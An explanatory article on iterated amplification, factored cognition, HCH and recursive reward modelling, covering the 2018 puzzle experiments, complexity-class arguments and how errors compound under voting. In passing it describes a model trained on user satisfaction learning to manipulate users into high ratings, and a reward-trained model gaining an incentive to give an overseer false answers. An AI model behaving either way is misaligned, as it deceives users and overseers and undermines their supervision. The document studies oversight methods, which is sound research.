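# Iterated amplification and factored cognition: from algorithmic puzzles to language models

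## What iterated amplification and factored cognition propose

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor reliably judge unaided. A person splits such a task into parts, copies of the model in training answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better model. Paul Christiano developed the idea in a series of posts starting in 2016. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei ran the first experiments at OpenAI and reported them in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

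Iterated amplification relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can divide complex thinking into small pieces, each of which someone can finish without knowing the whole. The name "factored cognition" also refers to the programme of experiments that tests this hypothesis. Iterated amplification and factored cognition are both part of scalable oversight, which refers both to the problem of supervising a model on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided and to the proposed methods for addressing it.

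### Tasks without a training signal

A model in training needs a training signal, a way to score or correct its outputs. Sometimes a program can supply one, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list is in order. In other cases people supply it by labeling images, demonstrating how to steer a robot, or comparing two outputs and picking the better one. A reward model is trained on such comparisons to predict which output people prefer, and it can then score outputs in their place during the rest of the training.

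For some tasks neither source is available. Christiano and colleagues mention setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of the network's activity to tell whether an automated defender is working well. One could in principle judge an economic policy by economic growth some years later, but a signal that arrives so late is of little use for training.

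Developers often train on a short-term measure that correlates with what they want instead. For example, user satisfaction might track long-term benefit to society fairly well until a model trained to maximize it learns to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The missing signal is a safety problem as well as a practical one because the harder a model optimizes a substitute measure, the further that measure can diverge from the real goal.

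### Amplification, distillation and their repetition

Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help to answer it. Amplification means letting the person (H), or a stand-in, answer a question with the help of several copies of the model (X). Amplify^H(X) denotes this combination of person and copies.

In the 2018 paper, H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help answer it. A copy of X returns an answer, A₁ = X(Q₁). H reads it, poses Q₂, and continues for a fixed number of subquestions k before writing down an answer A to the original question. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019), first posted in October 2016, gives an example in which a weak question-answering system is asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water and returns "I don't know". The system already has the facts needed to answer, and a person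 can plan how to use them. The person asks how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

Distillation trains a model to directly give the answers that a slower or larger process produced. X trains on pairs (Q, A) from Amplify^H(X) and learns to predict A from Q without subquestions. This would require H to answer a great many questions, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, which learns from records of H's work to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines their answers. Most of the training data then comes from Amplify^H′(X). They expect H′ to need far fewer examples than X would need from an expert, because dividing a question with help is easier than answering it alone.

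Iterated amplification repeats the two steps, so that each new model helps produce the training signal for the next. At first X answers at random, so Amplify^H(X) amounts to H working alone, and X learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use X's answers to these questions to answer somewhat harder ones, which X learns to answer in turn. As X improves, so does Amplify^H(X), the target it is trained towards.

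Simple arithmetic shows why one might expect this method to scale. If H always asks k subquestions and distillation loses nothing, then X does the work of one person after one round, of a person with k helpers after two rounds, and of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people after n rounds. With ten subquestions and six rounds, that makes 111,111 people. Nobody has to assemble them, because each training example still requires only one round of dividing and combining, plus k calls to the current model.

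Decomposition serves only to generate training data, so the finished model need not contain the tree. X may learn to solve the problem as a whole, using a method very different from H's procedure. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it whole.

### Comparing two transit systems

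The paper's appendix gives an example of the intended kind of task, choosing between two designs for a city's public transit. One could train a model to imitate human judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. One could instead train it to predict how transit systems perform in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

Under iterated amplification, H starts by asking which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what risks each one carries. Copies of X can divide these questions further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders each design serves well or badly, on forecasts of capacity and use, and on performance, which depends on average speeds, waiting times and how often delays occur. Total cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption from building work. Weighing costs now against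 costs later depends on interest rates on debt and the returns on other uses of the money. A few levels down, the questions look like ordinary work for an analyst, such as finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost.

Combining the subanswers requires value judgments, such as how to compare different benefits and which risks are acceptable. In the proposal, H makes these judgments, and X learns them along with the facts.

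H does not have to break the task down well. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X working together do just 10% better than one copy, their answer is still worth training on. They also expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than a team of people. The copies can work one after another when the task does not allow parallel work, and because each is trained only to solve the problem it is given, H does not have to manage competing interests among them.

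### The likeness to AlphaZero, and the missing scoreboard

The procedure closely resembles expert iteration, the training method behind DeepMind's board-game programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network proposes promising moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using the network to guide which continuations it explores, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The network then trains to predict the move the search chose. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post of October 2017, describes tree search as an amplification of the network; training the network on the search results is the distillation step.

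The rules of Go determine who won, and iterated amplification has no equivalent. Commenters on the post pointed out that even if both players in a simulated game of Go move at random, somebody wins, and that result moves the network's estimates back towards the truth. One participant in the discussion agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable in training.

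In iterated amplification, a good answer is defined only by H's choices about which subquestions to ask and how to interpret the replies. If there were an external measure of quality, H would be unnecessary, because a program could search for the predictor that scored best. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and iterated amplification as building one from scratch. This is why the method is attractive for tasks that nobody can score. But if H has a bad habit in dividing questions, X learns it, the next round's helpers have it too, and no final result exposes the error.

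### Factored cognition and HCH

Researchers can study, without training any model, whether people can divide hard thinking in the way H must. Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller and whose board included Christiano, made this its main project and was presenting early work by spring 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes for a task and 100 assistants who are as capable and motivated as you are. Each of them also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but they are so fast that you see their answers immediately. Each assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on. The question is what such an arrangement could and could not accomplish.

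The difficulty is that nobody learns anything over time. Each person sees a question, perhaps some material to consult, and the answers to their own subquestions, and then leaves. If the question is about a hundred-page design document, nobody reads all of it. Christiano and colleagues envisage H looking at small parts as needed and passing on questions that depend on smaller and smaller parts, until the remaining questions concern isolated facts.

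Christiano had described the limiting case in January 2016 under the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an imaginary machine that answers any question exactly as a certain person would if that person could consult the machine. It amounts to an endless tree of perfect copies of the person, each of whom can put subquestions to further copies. Nobody could build HCH, but it defines precisely what the method aims at, and Christiano offered it as the best specification he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

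*Capability amplification* derives the connection with training in a few steps. It starts from a policy ∅ that never answers anything, and writes A⁺ for the amplification of a policy A. Then ∅⁺ is a procedure that uses only the person. ∅⁺⁺ uses the person and ∅⁺, so it also reduces to calls on the person, and the same holds at every later step. Under some simplifying assumptions the sequence converges to a fixed point, which Christiano calls Ω and describes as very similar to HCH. If Ω cannot do something, no number of rounds of amplification will achieve it. Christiano's test case is whether people who have never learned calculus, each working for a single day, could write a textbook on general relativity. Very likely none of them could understand the theory in that time, so the understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write correct sentences about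 it.

Experiments on factored cognition come in two forms. Factored generation divides the work of producing an answer, such as drafting a transit plan. Factored evaluation divides the work of judging someone else's answer, such as deciding which of two finished plans is better. Christiano suspected that judging is only superficially easier than producing, because people who can evaluate arguments together already have most of what they need to construct them together.

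Dividing the work also changes what a supervisor can reward. Process supervision rewards a model for the quality of its individual reasoning steps, while outcome supervision rewards only its final result. Ought's later primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, places machine learning systems on a spectrum between the two, with systems built on human-understandable task decompositions at the process end.

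### Recursive reward modelling

Christiano collected his posts in the sequence *Iterated Amplification* in late October 2018. A few weeks later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at DeepMind, proposed a closely related method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. An agent A₁ first trains on a reward model learned from a user's feedback. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, which trains on the resulting feedback and helps evaluate A₃, and so on.

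Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for each piece of feedback would be too slow, so the user relies on an assistant that summarizes the plot, checks spelling, tracks character development and assesses the flow of the prose. Each task is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistant on them with ordinary reward modelling.

Recursive reward modelling is iterated amplification with a learned reward instead of imitation. The user divides only the task of evaluating the novel, and the agent can write it by any method. Leike and colleagues compare this with training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, as the 2018 version of iterated amplification does. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, such a model would generate questions about the country's population, the yearly consumption per Dane and how long pineapples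 keep. They expect imitation to produce systems that people can understand and trust more readily, but they doubt that it would always match recursive reward modelling on cost and performance.

Their alternative requires that evaluating an outcome be easier than producing it. It also requires the user's list of things to check to be complete, because the agent may push any aspect missing from the list in an arbitrary direction. They leave open whether small mistakes by A₁ grow into large ones further up the chain. Debate, a third method from the same year, relies on a similar recursion. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them.

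### What has to be true for the method to work

Iterated amplification needs three claims to hold. One is that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption and support it mainly by pointing to human organizations, which often outperform any of their members. OpenAI says the person must be able to see clear smaller components in a piece of the task and to do the smallest pieces, such as telling whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The requirement is modest for a single round, as the 10% figure suggests, but the method is meant for tasks far beyond any one person, and those require the gains to continue round after round. Those gains can level off. Christiano calls such a ceiling an obstruction, which he defines as a split of all possible policies into two groups such that amplification cannot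 raise any member of the lower group to the level of any member of the upper one.

Distillation also has to preserve the gain. X must learn to give in one step the answers that H and several copies of X worked out in many, and whatever it fails to learn makes the copies less useful in the next round. It must learn to answer the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. If H asks something unlike anything in training, X's answer may be worthless, so the designer has to choose training questions that cover everything H might delegate. The 2018 experiments on algorithmic puzzles bear mostly on whether distillation can preserve the gain.

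Finally, the trained model must still pursue what the person wanted, and greater ability does not guarantee this. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* requires the amplifying step to improve a policy while preserving its alignment. Christiano thinks tree search towards some simple goal in the real world would fail this test, while letting a policy that already "wants" to be aligned think for longer might pass it. Distillation must also preserve alignment, because a model can reproduce every answer in its training data and still behave differently on new questions. One commenter on the post thought that making distillation safe was the hardest challenge of the whole approach.

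## The 2018 experiments on algorithmic puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five puzzles from computer science, each of which an ordinary program can solve exactly. H was also a program, which split every question by a hard-coded rule and combined the replies mechanically. OpenAI explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that using a real person would have introduced complications. Its announcement said the puzzles have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". This imitates the situation the method is meant for, in which someone knows how to put the pieces of a solution together but cannot supply the whole. Because the solutions were in fact known, the researchers could check X's answers afterwards.

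### The five puzzles

In each puzzle, X receives a context (a set of short facts, such as the edges of a graph) and answers questions about it. The puzzle size N grows from 8 to 64 during training. The table describes the puzzles at full size, outlines H's rule for each, and gives the total number of calls to H during training.

| Puzzle | Context | Question | H's rule | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
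| Permutation powering | A permutation σ, which rearranges 64 elements | Where does x end up after p applications of σ, for p from 2 to 63? | Take half the steps, then the other half, then one more if p is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f of two numbers from 1 to 8, and 64 definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
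| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum of the values over all strings that match a pattern such as 0∗∗1∗0? | Put 0 in place of the first wildcard, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | 64 vertices in eight separate trees, each with one labelled vertex | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way from x to the labelled one, and ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
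| Shortest path | A directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the way, and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

H can also ask what Christiano and colleagues call primitive questions, such as "what is σ(x)?" or "is there an edge from x to y?". H immediately receives the correct answers, which do not come from X. Because H never sees the full set of facts, these questions are its only way to learn about the context.

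Applying H's rule recursively until only lookups remain would be slow. A pattern with six wildcards would require 64 lookups, and σ⁶³(x) would require 63 steps, no better than following the permutation one element at a time. During training, H splits a question only once and X answers the subquestions, so σ⁶³(x) takes two calls to X and one lookup.

### The training loop

Four processes run in parallel throughout training.

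1. One process draws a question Q, lets H work on it with the current X, and stores the transcript, which consists of the question, each subquestion with its reply, and H's final answer A.
2. Another trains the predictor H′ on the transcripts.
3. A third draws many more questions, answers them with H′ and X together, and keeps the pairs (Q, A).
4. The last trains X to produce A when it receives Q.

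Only the recording process calls H, which keeps the number of calls low. H′ still needs new transcripts throughout training because it has to predict how H will react to X's replies, which keep changing.

X is a Transformer, the type of neural network that large language models use. It starts with no prior training and uses a vocabulary of only 10 to 30 symbols. Unlike H and H′, it reads the whole context. The training code encodes each context once and reuses the encoding for a batch of questions and their subquestions, which made training about ten times faster.

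Because X helps generate its own training targets, a sudden drop in its performance could spoil the data it learns from next. The process that generates answers therefore uses an average of X over the last 1,000 batches instead of the newest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

The puzzles grow as X improves. Training starts at N = 8, and N increases whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the answers in its current dataset. H′ and X produce those answers, so the rule measures how well X agrees with its own targets, without using the true solutions. The rule excludes answers of "?", which H returns when the replies are inconsistent or inconclusive, because X can easily learn to predict "?" without mastering the puzzle. About half the training puzzles have the current maximum size, and the rest are mostly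 smaller.

### A permutation worked by hand

Suppose that a permutation contains the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 1, so that σ(1) = 3, σ(3) = 5, σ(5) = 2 and σ(2) = 1. The question is σ⁵(1), the element reached from 1 after five steps. H's rule has one form for even powers and one for odd:

σ²ᵖ(x) = σᵖ(σᵖ(x))

σ²ᵖ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵖ(σᵖ(x)))

Five is 2 × 2 + 1, so H needs σ(σ²(σ²(1))). H first asks X for σ²(1), and X answers 5. H then asks X for σ²(5), and X answers 1. The last step, σ(1), is a primitive question, so H receives the true answer, 3. H then answers the original question with 3.

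X now trains to answer 3 when it receives this permutation and the question σ⁵(1). The two subquestions are not part of the training example. Since every context contains a new random permutation, X cannot succeed by memorizing that the answer is 3. It has to find its own way to compute fifth powers from the list of facts.

X could answer the subquestions because it had already learned squares in the same way. H can find σ²(1) without help by looking up σ(1) = 3 and then σ(3) = 5, so the answer is 5. Once X can do fifth powers, H can compute tenth powers by asking X for σ⁵(1), which is 3, and then for σ⁵(3), which is 5, so σ¹⁰(1) = 5. One further lookup gives σ¹¹(1) = 2. The powers fall into five levels: 2 and 3, which H can do alone, then 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63.

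Early in training, X is often wrong. If it wrongly answers 7 for σ²(1), H asks for σ²(7), continues from there and almost certainly gives a wrong answer. X then trains on that answer. The permutation rule has no step at which H could notice the mistake. The mistake disappears only because the targets for σ² come from lookups and are correct, so X eventually learns squares and the targets for σ⁵ improve too.

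For this puzzle, correct lookups also answer the worry that iterated amplification has nothing like the result of a Go game to correct its errors. If every lookup is correct, H's rule determines the squares and cubes, which determine the fourth to seventh powers, and so on up to the 63rd. Only the true answers satisfy the rule at every level, so a perfectly trained X could not settle on a consistent set of wrong answers.

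### How accuracy rises through the levels

Christiano and colleagues plot accuracy on the permutation puzzle separately for each level. The combination of H′ and X quickly reaches 100% on squares and cubes, because H′ can answer these without X's help. X's accuracy follows as it learns to imitate those answers. Accuracy on powers 4 to 7 then begins to rise, and the pattern repeats at each level up to powers 32 to 63. These stages don't have to be scheduled, because the training data includes questions from all levels from the start and X cannot learn the higher levels until it has learned the lower ones.

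At any given moment accuracy falls from level to level. If Aₙ is the accuracy of H′ and X together at level n, and Xₙ is the accuracy of X alone, the order is

A₁ > X₁ > A₂ > X₂ > A₃ > …

X is less accurate than the combination at the same level because it imitates the combination imperfectly. The combination at the next level is slightly less accurate than X at the current one because it needs several correct replies at once. If X is right about squares 95% of the time and its errors are independent, both replies needed for σ⁵ will be right about 90% of the time, and errors compound like this at each level. The curves are also sawtooth-shaped because X's accuracy drops each time the puzzles get larger.

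In the permutation task, therefore, H′ and X together outperformed X alone throughout training. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, later proposed using such a gap after training as well, by splitting a hard question and calling the model several times when a single call is likely to be wrong. The goal of the 2018 experiments was instead to get X to answer well in one call.

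### Performance and cost

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning, which trains the same kind of network directly on correct answers to questions of all sizes. They did not expect amplification to do better, since it starts with less information. They report that it solved all five puzzles with "at worst a modest slowdown", and they present the results as learning curves on a separate test set. A third of the test puzzles have size 64, a third have size 8, and the rest lie in between. The small puzzles could hide failures on large ones, but Christiano and colleagues say that the curves look essentially the same on the most difficult puzzles reached so far.

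Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, roughly a thousand times fewer. Amplification reduced only what the expert had to supply. X still needed millions of examples, but H′ and X generated almost all of them. A training run had between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 contexts, with up to 64 or 128 questions for each context. The lower figures give 320 million questions if every context is full size. Each generated pair was used about ten times, so there were about 32 million different pairs, or fewer, since contexts were smaller early in training.

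To generate an answer to one question, the training process calls both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times. Because X trains on each answer about ten times, generating an answer takes about as much computation as learning from it, so the total computation per question roughly doubles. The researchers generated the data in parallel on a separate machine, so wall-clock training time did not increase.

The saving in expert labour matters most for real tasks, where H is a person whose time is expensive. The number of examples H′ needs depends on how simple H's rule is. The rule for permutations fits on two lines, and H′ learned it from 7,000 calls. Christiano and colleagues expect the saving to carry over to realistic tasks, but they also expect those tasks to need far more examples, and they suggest that imitating a person might require a high-quality language model.

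### Shortest path and the question that repeats itself

The table gives a simplified rule for shortest path. To find the distance from x to y, H first checks for an edge from x to y. If there is one, the answer is 1. Otherwise, H asks X for the first vertex z on the way to y and checks for an edge from x to z. If there is no such edge, H returns "?". If there is one, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds 1. This is a proper division because z should be closer to y than x is.

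Finding the first vertex is harder, and H handles it by asking X the very same question again: what is the first vertex on the way from x to y? It then obtains a second candidate, w, either by asking X that question once more or by taking a random neighbour of x, with the choice between these also left to chance. H checks which of the two candidates are neighbours of x. If neither is, it returns a random neighbour, and if only one is, it returns that one. If both are, H asks X how far each of them is from the destination and returns the closer. (The printed rule measures the distance to z, which is itself one of the candidates and must be a slip for y.)

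For example, suppose x has edges to a and b, a is one step from y, and b is four steps from y. At first, X wrongly answers b. On some later attempt the random neighbour is a, so H compares a with b. X has already learned to recognize distances of 1, because H can establish them with a single lookup. As long as X gives any larger number for b, H returns a, and X trains on a as the new answer. To find the distance from x to y, H can now ask for the first vertex, get a, ask for the distance from a to y, get 1, and answer 2. In this way, X learns correct distances for vertices farther and farther from the destination, while repeated comparisons improve its choice of first vertex.

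The rule for the first vertex therefore takes X's current answer to a question and returns one that is somewhat better on average, rather than splitting the question into smaller ones. If H applied the rule recursively without a partly trained X, it would ask the same question forever and never reach a simplest case. The method works here because X improves between attempts. This is more like the way a program such as AlphaZero improves its choice of move by looking ahead than like dividing a design document among a hundred assistants.

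Evans and colleagues describe the rule as slightly more complicated than the textbook recursion for shortest paths, which takes the minimum over every vertex adjacent to the destination. H considers at most two candidates at a time and relies on training to complete the minimisation. This is fairly easy here because each vertex has only two outgoing edges on average and a random neighbour will often be the right one.

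Union find uses similar ideas, so two of the five puzzles depend partly on repeated improvement. These two also needed the most calls to H. They support Christiano and colleagues' claim that a decomposition only has to help a little for the method to work. They are weaker evidence for the factored cognition hypothesis than the other three, because part of what X learned in them did not come from dividing problems into parts.

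### Simplifications that the 2018 paper declares

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications. The most important is that every puzzle had a known decomposition, which a program carried out. They say that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also don't show whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. H applied the same correct rule every time, so the experiments did not test what happens when H splits a problem badly or inconsistently.

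They also chose puzzles with known solutions, which made the experiments easier to run and score. No such solutions exist for the tasks they care about in the long run. The training loop did not use the known solutions, but the researchers did, in more ways than those listed. They chose the learning rate and related settings based on early experiments with supervised learning, and added one component to the network because it had done well in such experiments. Someone training a model to judge transit systems could not tune it this way and would have to take the settings from another task.

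X learned by imitating answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead involve deriving a reward model from the amplified system and training X to maximize its score. The 2018 experiments did not test this.

The last item on their list is the need for training questions that cover every subquestion H might ask. In the permutation puzzle, the researchers drew one of the five levels with equal chances, then a power within it. Drawing powers from 2 to 63 uniformly at random would have made more than half of them 32 or higher and only about 3% squares and cubes, which all the higher powers depend on. Halving a power always leads to the level below, so every subquestion was already well represented in training. The researchers could arrange this because they had written H's rule and knew exactly which subquestions it would produce, whereas a designer would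 have to guess what a person in the role of H would ask.

### Assumptions that the list leaves out

The puzzles had other features that also made the method easier to apply, but these are apparent only when the puzzles are compared with the tasks for which Christiano and colleagues proposed it.

Every chain of reasoning in the experiments ended in primitive questions whose true answers H could look up without error. This appears in the description of the puzzles but not in the list of simplifications. In the transit example, an analyst can be wrong about the lowest questions, such as what comparable projects cost or how often delays are likely to occur. Further training corrects X's early mistakes about σ², but a wrong answer to one of these lowest questions would remain in the targets for every level above it.

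Answers were also short and exact. X returned a number, a label or the name of a vertex, and H combined replies by adding them, adding 1 or looking up a value in a table, so H didn't have to leave out any information. By contrast, a useful reply to "which groups of riders does this design serve badly?" might be a page long and full of qualifications, and H would have to decide which of them to pass on. Exact answers also kept value judgments out of the experiments, since X only had to learn correct answers.

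Isolating the parts did no harm either. σ²(1) is 5 whether or not it is needed for σ⁵(1), so a copy of X can answer without knowing the original question. The copies were also much less isolated than the helpers in Ought's version of factored cognition. Each copy had the complete context and lacked only the original question and the replies to the other subquestions. Only H lacked an overview. The experiments show that a program can direct work on a puzzle without access to the whole of it, provided its helpers have that access. They did not test helpers that each have access to only a fragment, which is the harder part of the hypothesis.

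Evans and colleagues point out that they trained a new model for each puzzle, and that each puzzle's questions broke down into smaller questions of the same kind. Shortest-path problems, for example, led to more shortest-path problems. H′ therefore had to learn only one small set of rules at a time. By contrast, a question about a transit plan leads to questions about construction costs, interest rates and commuters' habits, which have little in common with each other or with the original. The puzzles also had a number, N, that indicated their difficulty, so training could begin with easy ones and gradually move to harder ones. It is not obvious how to rank questions about economic policy by difficulty, or whether the harder ones always split into questions from the rank below. Iterated amplification requires that people can break down every task into slightly easier ones, which Evans and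 colleagues call a strong assumption.

Distillation also had an advantage, because every puzzle had a fast direct solution. The comparison with supervised learning confirms that the network could learn to produce the right answers in a single call, and the experiments showed that it could also learn them from targets it had helped to generate. On other tasks, a network may be unable to learn to answer in a single call at all. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large integers. A person can break down 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and larger products into many such steps, but a small network of a simple type cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from correct answers. Training it on its own answers would generally make the task harder. They note that, in general, one cannot compress an exponentially growing tree of calls to a model into a single call. An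 imperfect compression can still be very useful, as in AlphaZero, whose network plays well without reproducing the search exactly. The 2018 puzzles do not show how much would be lost on a task where the network cannot learn the full answer.

Nothing in the experiments gave X an incentive to mislead H. X gave wrong answers because it was only partly trained, and training pushed it only towards the answers that H′ and X had produced together. This could change if developers trained X to maximize a reward, as Christiano and colleagues expect for many applications. Training would then reinforce a false answer that earned a high score just as it would a true one. H's few safeguards against inconsistent replies were designed for honest errors. In the shortest-path puzzle, for instance, H would reject a first vertex that is not a neighbour of x, but could not check a false distance.

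## Theoretical arguments about dividing problems

For tasks without the ready-made rules of algorithmic puzzles, researchers have made theoretical arguments about which problems people can divide and whether a system is safe if each of its parts is safe.

### What an ideal tree of people could compute

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the resources needed to solve them grow with the length n of the question. A problem belongs to the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows like a polynomial, such as n² or n³. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes far longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

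In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei used these classes to compare training methods. They replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time program H and put no limit on the model's computing power. A model that imitates H's answers stays within P. If H only judges answers, the model can reach NP, because it can find solutions that H could check but not produce. Debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE.

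One of their examples, counting primes, also shows what amplification could do. There are about 18 billion billion whole numbers below 2⁶⁴, far too many to test one by one. H can ask one copy of X for the number of primes in the lower half of the range, ask another for the number in the upper half, and add the two. After 64 halvings, each question concerns a single number, which H can test directly. The full tree of questions is enormous but only 64 levels deep, so a computer can work through it with little memory, and the problem therefore lies in PSPACE.

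Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) extends the analysis to HCH and related methods. It assumes that H can reliably carry out any polynomial-time procedure, that training can produce an arbitrarily powerful model, and that H can consult this model during training. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, H has some strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly, even if H cannot verify the answer.

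His first result concerns weak HCH, in which people exchange only ordinary text, so every message must be short enough for H to read. Every problem in PSPACE has a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that solves it using a tape of polynomial length. H receives the machine's state and the whole tape, carries out one step, and asks X to continue from there. If X is right about every position t steps from the end, H is right about every position t + 1 steps from the end. By induction, H is right about the starting position.

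A follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), extended the result to EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. The tape may now be far too long for any message, so each question asks about a single symbol at a numbered step. To find the machine's state and current symbol at step i, H asks for the state and symbol at step i − 1 and for the symbols just to the left and right, then applies the machine's rule. The questions stay short because even a huge step number takes few digits to write.

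In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers to stored texts of any length. H can then follow an unlimited tape one symbol at a time, so strong HCH can solve any problem in R, the class of problems that some program solves in finite time. Real computers have finite memory, so this result is the furthest from anything developers could build.

| Class | Problems in it | Idealized method | What the method requires |
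|---|---|---|---|
| P | A program solves them in polynomial time | Imitation of H | H answers alone |
| NP | A program checks solutions in polynomial time | Training on H's verdicts | X finds solutions that H can check |
| PSPACE | A program solves them with polynomial memory | Debate; weak HCH in the first proof | Perfect play in debate; in HCH, H passes on the whole tape |
| EXP | A program solves them in exponential time | Weak HCH in the second proof; recursive reward modelling | H asks about one symbol at one step |
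| R | A program solves them in finite time | Strong HCH | Messages contain pointers to texts of any length |

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so the methods might solve harder problems. The results also don't account for the number of training rounds. Even with perfect distillation, each round adds only one level to the tree. Counting primes below 2⁶⁴ takes about 64 rounds, but the construction for EXP goes back one machine step at a time and may need exponentially many. No general method can cut this to a polynomial number unless EXP equals PSPACE, because a computer can evaluate any tree with polynomial depth and short messages in polynomial memory.

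### Why the theorems do not supply the divisions

In each of Hubinger's proofs about HCH, H simulates a program that already solves the problem. To choose between two transit plans this way, H would first need a program that chooses between transit plans. The theorems show that a suitable set of subquestions exists, but not how a person could find one.

Assuming an optimal model is just as demanding. The best known algorithm for counting primes takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n bits, or about four billion steps for 64 bits, while the idealized X gives the count in a single call. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. One commenter on Hubinger's post went further, arguing that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then nobody can build the ideal policies, and safety arguments about those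 policies do not cover the systems people build.

Another commenter objected to the assumption about H. People can solve small instances of problems that are very hard in general, but they cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention.

Later theory has strengthened some of the formal results. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits a judge needs to inspect grows only logarithmically with the question's length. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it merely "tempting" to infer from the PSPACE result that a human judge could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

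The theorems show that HCH can solve very hard problems even when no participant sees more than a few symbols. This answers one objection to factored cognition, that short messages and a narrow view are obstacles in themselves. If people fail under such conditions, it is more likely because they cannot find a good way to divide the problem or because they make mistakes.

### How errors multiply and what voting repairs

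The proofs assume that H never makes a mistake. If H can make mistakes, and an answer needs n independent parts that are each right with probability p, then all n are right with probability pⁿ. With 64 parts that are each right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right only about 53% of the time. For the whole answer to be right 99% of the time, each part could fail only about once in 6,400 attempts.

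Larger trees require each person to be more reliable. In the earlier example of 111,111 people, an even chance that nobody makes a mistake requires each person to err only about once in 160,000 times.

Not every mistake makes the final answer wrong, however. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, but one wrong figure among a hundred comparable projects barely changes their average cost. So n in the formula should count only the parts in which one error changes the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies computations whose output stays the same if at most a small fraction of the answers they consult are wrong. It shows that a verifier can check these computations with a single AI system instead of two competing debaters.

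H can also put the same question to several copies and take the majority answer. With three copies, a part fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)³. If each copy is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, voting has the following effect:

| Copies per part | A part fails about once in | All 64 parts right | All 111,111 parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
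| 1 | 100 | 53% | practically never |
| 3 | 3,400 | 98% | practically never |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 33% |
| 7 | 2.9 million | over 99.9% | 96% |

A modest increase in the number of votes is therefore enough to keep a very large tree reliable. The copies must be right more than half the time, because otherwise voting on a yes-or-no question makes the answer less reliable. H also needs a way to tell when two answers agree, which is easy for numbers and hard for page-long assessments.

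The gain from voting depends on the copies making independent errors. Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer to 0.2% of questions. Voting then cannot push a part's failure rate below 0.2%, so 64 parts are all correct at most 88% of the time, and the large tree still almost never succeeds. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they are likely to share misunderstandings. They may also have learned the same mistakes from H.

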